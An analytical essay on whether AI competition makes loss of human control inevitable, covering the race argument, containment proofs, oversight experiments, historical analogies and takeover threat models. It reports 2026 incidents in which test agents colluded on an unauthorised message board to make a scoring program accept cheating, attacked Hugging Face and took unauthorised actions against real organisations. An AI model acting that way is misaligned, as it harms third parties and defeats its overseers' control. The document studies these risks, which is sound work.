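# Does competition make AI beyond human control unavoidable?

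## The claim and the argument behind it

Some people believe that competition makes AI beyond human control unavoidable. They fear that an AI system could become so much more capable than its makers that nobody could direct, correct or stop it. They also think that no company or country can risk not building such a system while its rivals work on one. Together, these beliefs seem to imply that people will lose control of AI even if hardly anyone wants that.

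Many of the people who give the warning also build the systems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in the summer of 2026. The signatories saw a real risk that AI would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and they wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down whenever safeguards fall behind, and Business Standard reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Two months later Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models eight days apart. Bloomberg's *OpenAI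 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the two companies as locked in a "heated battle".

AI developers say that a company that slows down alone loses customers, capital and researchers to competitors that don't, and the danger remains.

### What the developers are building, and who is racing

Most leading AI systems are language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text and other data to respond to whatever a user gives them. An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to tools, that works on a task over many steps. It may run code, search the web and operate other software without a person directing each action.

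*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines general AI, usually abbreviated to AGI, as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Others define it differently, which is one reason people disagree about whether it exists yet. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* still called general AI hypothetical.

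The argument is about superintelligence, an AI system that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A person could accept the whole argument and still think today's AI products are quite manageable.

A race here means a competition in which each developer gains from reaching a capability before its rivals. The few leading competitors are mostly American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 models launched by four of them (all but xAI) between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 over the year to that point. Chinese companies such as Alibaba also compete, and governments have begun to describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme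 on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI.

These companies plainly compete to sell better models, but calling this a "race" can presume that someone gains by being first to *superintelligence*. That is a separate question, and much of the argument depends on it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that both superpowers are in such a race, because in their judgment China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

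### Where the argument comes from

The worry about control is older than the worry about competition. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that a machine must remain subject to the people who made it. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His main concern was that people might be able in principle to work out what a machine is doing, but too late to stop it, as a driver may see the wall only when the car has hit it.

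Wiener also compared the machine to a slave whose master wants him both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. His paper hardly discusses rivalry, except in a passage on war, where he says that a machine that learned from war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

The idea that machine intelligence could run away comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough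 to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened the same paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He therefore gave a reason to hurry, but hurrying would help only if the machine were docile in this way.

Competition became central to the argument with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

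Vinge also thought that no one could confine such a machine. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour versions without them.

### The four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

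1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. A system more capable and less predictable than its makers is likely to escape their control.
3. Each developer gains by pressing on, whatever the others do.
4. Nobody can bind the rivals to stop.

Therefore someone will build a superintelligence, and people will lose control of it.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Premise 2 is only a claim about what is likely, and people may fail to build something even if they can build it and would gain from it. A careful defender would conclude only that loss of control is likely, which would still be alarming.

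**Premise 1** depends on what superintelligence means and whether any method can produce it. Vinge allowed that it might never happen, for instance if brains compute far more than most researchers assume. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Such a system would be closer to general AI than to superintelligence.

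The flagship models of November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) and Google's Gemini 4 line, which Google completed on 18 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Even in Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.2 does not lead on every test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a human programmer needs for the tasks a model can complete. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that this time grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AI is now also speeding up AI development. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to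 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

These numbers are uncertain. METR's interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, though the growth rate looks more certain than the task lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Outsiders also can't check much of the report on Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

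METR's tests are also limited in what they cover, because most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that models handle far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

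So there is good evidence of fast progress on checkable work, but much less evidence of fast progress on the judgment a superintelligence would need. The finding about Anthropic bears most directly on premise 1, because Good's explosion begins when machines improve the design of machines. But people still direct that research, and OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening. Premise 1 is unproven, but it is now plausible enough that doubts about it don't justify dismissing the rest of the argument.

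**Premise 2** concerns control, the ability of people to direct, correct and stop a system, even when it would otherwise act differently. Wiener's point about speed and Vinge's about confinement support the premise. The 2026 incidents in which models got around containment during tests offer more modest support, though none of those models was a superintelligence. The dispute is over whether a capability gap is enough by itself to defeat control, or whether the outcome depends on how people build the system and what they let it do.

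**Premise 3** is that the structure of the race makes pressing on a dominant strategy, which in game theory means the best choice for a player whatever the others do. The commercial incentive to press on is clear. As Quartz noted, Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in an essay in early 2026.

**Premise 4** concerns whether rivals could commit to holding back and check that the others had done so. It differs from premise 3 because a company may be right that it cannot stop alone and still be able to stop along with everyone else. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" take roughly this position. They asked the US government to back international work on tools for slowing down, which would make little sense if they thought premise 4 was true. Amodei's proposals, which range from outside evaluators to common industry standards to agreements between countries,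 also depend on premise 4 being false. Vinge accepted all four premises, but many of the developers who say they cannot stop alone accept at most three.

### The strain between premises 2 and 3

Suppose that premise 2 is true, that every developer believes it, and that all but one have held back. If the remaining developer presses on, it gets a superintelligence that probably neither it nor its rivals can control or use. If the system's aims are hostile or indifferent to people, the developer suffers the consequences along with everyone else. It would do better to hold back too, which contradicts premise 3, that each developer gains by pressing on *whatever the others do*.

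Rendall and colleagues make a related point about countries. A country that reached superintelligence first and kept control of it might dominate the others, but if the system escaped control, the system itself might dominate. The dominance that countries are racing for therefore requires keeping control, which premise 2 makes unlikely. Their reason to race weakens as loss of control becomes more likely.

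Vinge's paper has the same tension. He argued that a ban only lets someone else get the machine first, which is a reason to race if getting it is worth something. A few paragraphs later, he argued that nobody can keep the machine confined.

The tension between premises 2 and 3 can be eased, but only by changing the argument. Developers might not believe premise 2, or might each believe it of everyone's system but their own. Then the race continues because of a mistake as well as competition, and evidence can correct the mistake. Or developers might expect an uncontrolled system to treat people well. Alignment, the match between what a system aims at and what its makers or users want, is different from control, so a well-aligned system could be beyond control and still do its makers some good. This preserves premise 3 but makes the conclusion much less frightening.

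The most plausible repair starts from Vinge's claim that there is an advantage in *every* advance in automation. He was surely right about nearly all of them, since each new model earns money and its makers can still switch it off. Premise 3 may hold at every step except the one that produces a system beyond control. A developer could know this and still continue, because nobody can say in advance which step that will be.

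## What it means to control a system more capable than its makers

Premise 2 is that a system more capable than its makers is likely to escape their control. Whether that is true depends on what the makers would have to be able to do, and "control" covers several abilities.

People can *predict* a system if they know what it will do before it does it. They can *direct* it if it works on the tasks they give it, *correct* it if they can change its behaviour when they dislike the results, and *stop* it if they can end its activity. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. An astronomer can predict an eclipse but can't change or stop it, and someone can switch off a random number generator without being able to predict its next number.

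Prediction is therefore not itself a form of control. It matters mainly because it buys time to react, as Wiener's driver shows.

*Control Inversion* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) counts human control as meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. By that standard, people arguably lack meaningful control of today's language models, since nobody fully understands how they work, even though companies routinely retrain and withdraw them. A weaker standard is enough for the argument about the race. People have lost control when no person or institution can reliably direct, correct or stop a system. By this standard, they haven't lost control of a system that nobody understands if it still shuts down on command.

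It also matters who can control the system. A company may be able to stop a model that its customers and its government can't. Some people are also assigned to oversee systems they can't control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) warns that rules requiring "human oversight" may write vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into law. An official who watches a system's output might satisfy such a rule even if she can't change what the system does.

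### Control and alignment

A superintelligence that ran a country's power grid, kept prices low and never hurt anyone would be aligned, but it would still be beyond human control if nobody could overrule it or switch it off. If people later wanted something different from the grid, they would depend on the system to comply.

An AI agent can be misaligned but still under human control. For example, a coding agent might prefer tampering with its tests to fixing a bug, but it is under control if it works on an isolated computer and an engineer reviews every change and can end the session at any time.

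The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided proposals for managing a superintelligence into two kinds, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues explain in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). "Capability control" limits what a system can do, for example by confining it, running it on inferior hardware or setting triggers that shut it down. "Motivation selection" tries to give it aims that make such limits unnecessary.

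When a chatbot refuses a user's request, the company that trained it still has control, even though the user doesn't. Aguirre pointed out in an earlier essay, Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, that ChatGPT refuses to help anyone mix a poison, even an OpenAI employee. He took this as a hint of what an uncontrolled system would be like, because the model doesn't do what people tell it to. But OpenAI trained the model to refuse and could train it differently.

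The two properties can also support each other. A system whose goals include accepting correction would be easier to control than one that accepts it only because it can't avoid it. Aguirre thinks perfect obedience is conceivable but that nobody knows how to produce it.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Suppose a club player plays the best chess program in the world. She can be almost certain that she will lose, but she can't predict how. If she could foresee every move the program would make, she could play those moves herself and be just as strong.

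Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is $d$ points below her opponent's, the standard formula gives her chance of winning as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}.$$

If draws are ignored, a chess player rated 400 points below her opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. At a gap of 800 points, her chance is 1 in 101, so someone who knows only the two ratings can forecast the result with 99% confidence without forecasting any of the moves. In real chess, where games can be drawn, these figures are her expected share of the points.

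So people can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the program's moves. This is comforting to someone the program is playing for and discouraging to its opponent.

Premise 2 needs a system whose ends are unknown or unwelcome, since otherwise there is no conflict between it and people. If people knew that a superintelligence aimed at what they wanted, including leaving them able to stop it, its surprising methods would be no reason to think it would escape. When there is a conflict, unpredictable methods explain why people would lose, because they would have to block a plan they couldn't foresee.

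A system's makers may find it hard to predict where its goal will lead, even when they chose the goal themselves. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat Bostrom's example of a superintelligence told to maximise happiness. It might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

A superintelligence would escape control only if its actions could also affect the people, machines and institutions able to stop it. The program that beats the world champion can't prevent anyone from unplugging it, because all it can do is make moves on the board. Those who accept premise 2 think a superintelligence could affect those able to stop it, since any system worth building can influence people and change things in the world. Those who reject the premise think people can decide how much of the world the system is able to affect. Most of the arguments below depend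 on which side is right.

### Arguments that control is impossible

Some researchers hold that no arrangement could work, even in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues offer the best-known proof, released in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021. They suppose that people have already written a perfect set of rules for preventing harm, and ask whether any computer program could apply it.

The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. The proof then goes as follows:

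1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if and only if T finishes.
4. The harm checker could therefore tell us whether T finishes, whatever T is. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

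Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict that it will do harm and letting it run otherwise. Containment in this sense needs a harm checker. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so the theorem applies to it.

The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must handle *every* program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't rule out an algorithm that gives answers for some programs. For example, a program that only adds two numbers clearly halts. Engineers building a superintelligence could write a program designed to be checked, instead of having to judge an arbitrary one, and refuse to run it until they had a proof.

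Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver as an illustration. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers, but particular cases can sometimes be settled. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether any program with five internal states could beat the record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that none could, and a computer checked the proof.

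Their definition of containment is also stricter than a cautious developer needs, because it requires a controller to block every harmful program and no harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out a controller that blocks every program it can't confirm is harmless. Such a controller would block many harmless programs, but it would let no harmful ones through. People can also stop a program without predicting what it will do. For example, a user can always end a program after an hour, even though there is no general way to tell whether a program will run forever.

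The proof also applies to much simpler machines. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They say it isn't obvious that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. Perhaps it wouldn't, but that would be because of what a superintelligence can do, not because of the halting problem.

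Their argument about usefulness is stronger. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has some property, works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as software for scheduling trains. A machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would take in the state of the whole world, which they think rules out such restrictions. If so, there is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how well people can check it. That is a serious problem, especially for developers under competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

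The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who think people can control general AI or superintelligence. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he observes that nobody has formally established this, and gathers evidence from several fields that they can't. In a journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he allows that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases.

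Control may be possible even if nobody has proved that it is. But the lack of proof may still be a good reason not to build the system, since people who want to create something this dangerous should be the ones to provide evidence that it can be controlled. Partial control might be enough, depending on what people can control. For example, a reliable way to stop the system might suffice even if nobody understands how it works.

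### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's case in *Control Inversion* depends less on mathematics. He argues that control is adversarial, with people trying to restrain something faster and more strategic than themselves. He also argues that the difference in speed and complexity would make control fail even if the system were perfectly aligned. He illustrates this with a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth the rate of the company he runs.

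If a company's staff think and work 50 times faster than its chief executive, his eight-hour night's sleep lasts 400 hours for them, or almost 17 days. A one-hour briefing is more than two days out of date by the time it ends. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how the staff, who mean well but can't wait for him, develop ways to work around him until the company can run in real time. Clark, who works at Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

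I find it persuasive about one kind of control, since the chief executive can't approve individual decisions. But he could set a budget in advance, forbid certain transactions, hire auditors who work at the company's speed, and arrange for the bank to freeze its accounts if they found anything wrong. He could also require the company to wait for him, but that would slow it down, and he would be tempted to drop the requirement. Aguirre recognizes this in his third argument, which is that competitive races and economic pressure to delegate undermine whatever control measures people devise.

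Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the relevant comparison is between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a firm that consists entirely of AI, rather than between unaided people and AI. On this view, the slower human executive can rely on fast AI help. But that help has to be trustworthy, and if it is trustworthy because it is less capable than the system it watches, control depends on how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one.

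Aguirre concedes that developers might in theory be able to build a controlled superintelligence if they used formally verified systems, built them with extreme care and made them more capable only gradually. As Keep The Future Human describes it, engineers would write a program to have a certain property, for instance that a person can shut it down, and then prove that it has that property. Aguirre thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of the industry's current priorities. His conclusion therefore applies to the approach developers are taking now, and it leaves open whether they could change it.

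### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

There is some experimental evidence on how weaker overseers do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to prevent an opponent from getting away with something. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and worked out how skill in each role rose with general ability. From this they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points more capable:

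| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

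For comparison, the chess formula gives 9% at that gap. Debate's result looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All of these numbers are too low to reassure anyone who had to rely on the overseer.

These estimates are also for the best arrangement of overseers. Engels and colleagues consider a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether a chain helps depends on the game. Suppose the opponent is 800 points more capable than the overseer, but the rules give the overseer an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. A single check then succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two about 83% and a chain of four about 88%. If the rules favour neither side, a single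 check succeeds 1% of the time and a chain of two does slightly worse.

In two of the games, Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than it helped the auditor, but only because more capable models produced more working flaws, not because they hid them better. The outcome therefore depended on how people had set up the game as well as on the gap in ability.

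The experiments are simple and the models are now old. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, and dealing with a model that deceives without being told to may be different. They also note that simulating an escape is different from escaping, and that in real oversight a failure at one step might make failure at the next more likely.

Even a small failure rate becomes serious when people have to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight carries a 1% risk of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 rounds, which is less than six years at one round a month. At a 10% risk, it takes seven rounds. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend reducing both the risk and how often people take it, but a race increases the frequency.

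### What the incidents of July 2026 show

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI. According to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them later joined the attack.

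The incident fits the chess example rather well. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarised the agents' work as a coordinated effort, over several days, to get the test's scoring program to accept cheating. It was predictable that agents in a test would pursue a high score, but few people would have guessed that hundreds of them would organise and attack another company to get it. Even one of the investigators, whose job involves anticipating such things, wrote a post on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents did not all behave alike. A comment under the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes one that declined to take part and called another agent's actions malicious.

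People did stop the agents, but late. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, but a LessWrong commenter complained that the terms of access were extremely restrictive.

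In a smaller incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. If the testers had known this rough rate in advance, they could have predicted how often runs would go wrong, but not which ones.

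Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents didn't break out of their test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. AISI asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

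AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity took place between 25 and 28 July. In both incidents, people couldn't predict what the agents would do and were slow to notice what they were doing, but could stop them once they knew. The incidents don't show whether people could stop a superintelligence, but they do show that being able to stop a system is of little use if no one notices what it is doing.

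### Control through institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think the discussion puts too much weight on intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that people can limit its power without being as capable as it is. They would rely on methods that other industries already use, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions, and on laws about what organisations may let AI do.

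An article on Understanding AI describes the resulting division of labour. Waymo's driverless cars make second-by-second driving decisions, and a military drone might do the same when flying. Generals would still decide which part of the battlefield it flies to and what kinds of target it attacks. This also partly answers the problem of the slow chief executive, because someone who decides only where to go and what is off limits doesn't need to keep up with every decision the machine makes.

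One reader objected that the article assumes a limit that AI can't cross. If AI eventually makes better strategic decisions too, the reader argued, people will have the same reason to hand those over. Superior skill does give people a reason to delegate, but they would still be *choosing* to do so. A general who keeps a decision that a machine would make better stays in control but makes a worse decision.

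Narayanan and Kapoor's reply therefore seems to me strong against the claim that a capability gap is enough to defeat control. It is weaker against the claim that people will lose control in practice, because limits on deployment work only while deployers follow them. A firm that makes its AI wait for human approval will be slower than a rival that doesn't. If control depends on such limits, whether premise 2 comes true depends partly on how developers behave in the race, and not just on the machines themselves.

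## Comparisons with other powerful beings and institutions

Nobody has tried to control a superintelligence, so people who argue about premise 2 often cite other cases where a weaker party faced a stronger one. Pessimists mention gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, while optimists mention governments and companies, which are far more powerful than any single citizen and still mostly obey the law.

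Four questions make the cases easier to compare: whether the weaker party created the stronger one, how large the gap in power was, what leverage the weaker party had, and how the case ended.

| Weaker and stronger party | Did the weaker make the stronger? | Gap | Hold of the weaker party | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | No | Very large, in intelligence | None | Gorillas survive where people let them |
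| Small children and adults | No | Large, but it closes | Adults' affection, and other adults | Usually well |
| The sorcerer's apprentice and his broom | Yes, by a spell | In stamina only | A command he has forgotten | A flood, until his master comes home |
| Roman emperors and the Praetorian Guard | Yes | In weapons close at hand | Pay, and armies elsewhere | The Guard killed several emperors, and Constantine abolished it in 312 |
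| Sultans of Egypt and the Mamluks, their slave soldiers | Yes | In arms and training | Pay and personal loyalty | The Mamluks took power in 1250 and kept it until 1517 |
| Aztecs and Incas, and the Spanish | No | In weapons and experience | Numbers | Conquest |
| Citizens and constitutional states | Yes | Large in power, small in intelligence | Votes, courts, labour, revolt | Control that often holds |
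| Shareholders and corporations | Yes | In information and resources | Law, audits, dismissal | Control that often holds |
| People and nuclear weapons | Yes | Vast in power, but the weapons have no intelligence | Possession, locks and codes | No use in war since 1945 |

A superintelligence would be made by people and be far more intelligent than they are, but no case in the table combines these two features. In the cases with a large gap in intelligence, the weaker party didn't make the stronger one. Where it did, the two were about equally intelligent, or the stronger had no intelligence at all. Each case can therefore test only part of premise 2.

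### Gorillas, children and adults

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could stay in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their future now depends almost entirely on what people do. Both gorilla species are critically endangered, mainly because of hunting, disease and the loss of forest.

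Few of the people who clear those forests dislike gorillas. Rendall and colleagues think the greatest danger from a superintelligence is similarly that it would harm people as a by-product of pursuing something else, for example by using up resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric plant, without hating ants.

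But gorillas never controlled humans. They didn't train the first humans, test them, or decide what they would be allowed to do. The comparison shows how little a less intelligent party can do once a more intelligent one is free to act as it likes, but it leaves out the period when the makers have most of the advantages. AI developers are in that period now.

Human dominance also depends heavily on language and accumulated knowledge, since a lone person without tools would do badly against a gorilla. This dependence isn't very reassuring about AI, because language models start with much of what people have written down.

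Rendall and colleagues also liken people trying to control a superintelligence determined to thwart them to small children trying to control an adult. In ordinary families, small children do get adults to feed them, carry them and get up at night, because their parents care about them and other adults may step in if the parents don't. But they can't overrule a parent who insists on bedtime. Mountain gorilla numbers have likewise risen since the 1980s because some people wanted the gorillas to survive. How the weaker party fares in these cases depends on what the stronger one wants, so the cases are evidence about alignment more than about control.

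### Servants that take orders literally

Wiener preferred stories in which people make or summon the powerful servant themselves. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company will pay them £200. Wiener concluded that magic grants wishes literally, giving people what they ask for instead of what they want.

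The golem of his title is a clay figure that, in legend, Rabbi Loew of Prague brought to life to protect the city's Jews. In some versions it turns violent, and the rabbi stops it by removing the holy name that animates it. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and then can't remember how to stop it. When he splits it with an axe, both halves carry water.

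The golem and the broom stop because somebody still knows how to stop them. The apprentice is saved by a master who is better at magic than he is, but the makers of a superintelligence would have nobody like that to call. Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligence would have a strong reason to prevent people from switching it off, whatever its aims, and that it could spread copies of itself through the internet. Switching off one machine might then achieve very little, just as the apprentice's axe fails to stop the broom.

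Modern language models aren't much like the broom in other ways, because they usually understand what a person means even when the instruction is vague. The problem of literal-mindedness now arises mostly in training. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a model does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score only approximates what they want, and capable models often score highly in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues cite the incidents of summer 2026 as evidence that models sometimes do this knowing that they are breaking the rules. Clearer instructions would have helped the apprentice, but they wouldn't help a developer whose model already understands the rule and breaks it anyway.

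### Armed servants who took power

Roman emperors needed armed bodyguards. Augustus made the Praetorian Guard a permanent force, and it was soon closer to the emperor than any other large body of troops. In AD 41 officers of the Guard killed Caligula, and guardsmen made his uncle Claudius emperor. In 193 the Guard killed Pertinax, who had tried to discipline it, and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who ruled for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the Danube legions and replaced the guardsmen with his own soldiers.

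The Guard could remove an emperor, but it needed another one to pay it, and the legions were much stronger. The Mamluks of Egypt had no such limits. They were slave soldiers, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, whom dealers sold as boys. Their owners converted them to Islam, trained them for years and usually freed them. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of them because he had rivals to fight, including relatives, and didn't trust his other troops. He died in 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. The Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders, and in May 1250 they killed his son and heir, Turanshah. One of their commanders soon became sultan.

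These rulers lost control to people who were no more intelligent than they were, so losing control does not require a large gap in intelligence. It was enough that the rulers depended on their soldiers for force and had nothing stronger to use against them.

The Mamluks are also the closest historical parallel to training an AI, because their owners tried to shape their motives from childhood. This largely worked, and al-Salih's soldiers fought hard for him. But while he was alive, soldiers loyal to him personally would have behaved much the same as soldiers loyal to his family. It became clear which kind he had only after his death. Rendall and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AI. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its behaviour, whatever goals produced it, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards.

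Turanshah had begun to promote his own followers over his father's Mamluks, who had reason to fear what he would do next. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people and an AI could be in a similar position before the AI reached superintelligence. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might expect them to try to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

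### Small armies and large empires

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over without being more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and he cites the Spanish conquests in the Americas as evidence. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon. Francisco Pizarro had a few hundred men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Kokotajlo also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

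Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so, and that they won largely because they had more experience with this kind of strategy and diplomacy. If so, an AI might need only the same advantage in cunning over its opponents that Cortés had over his, rather than fantastic inventions.

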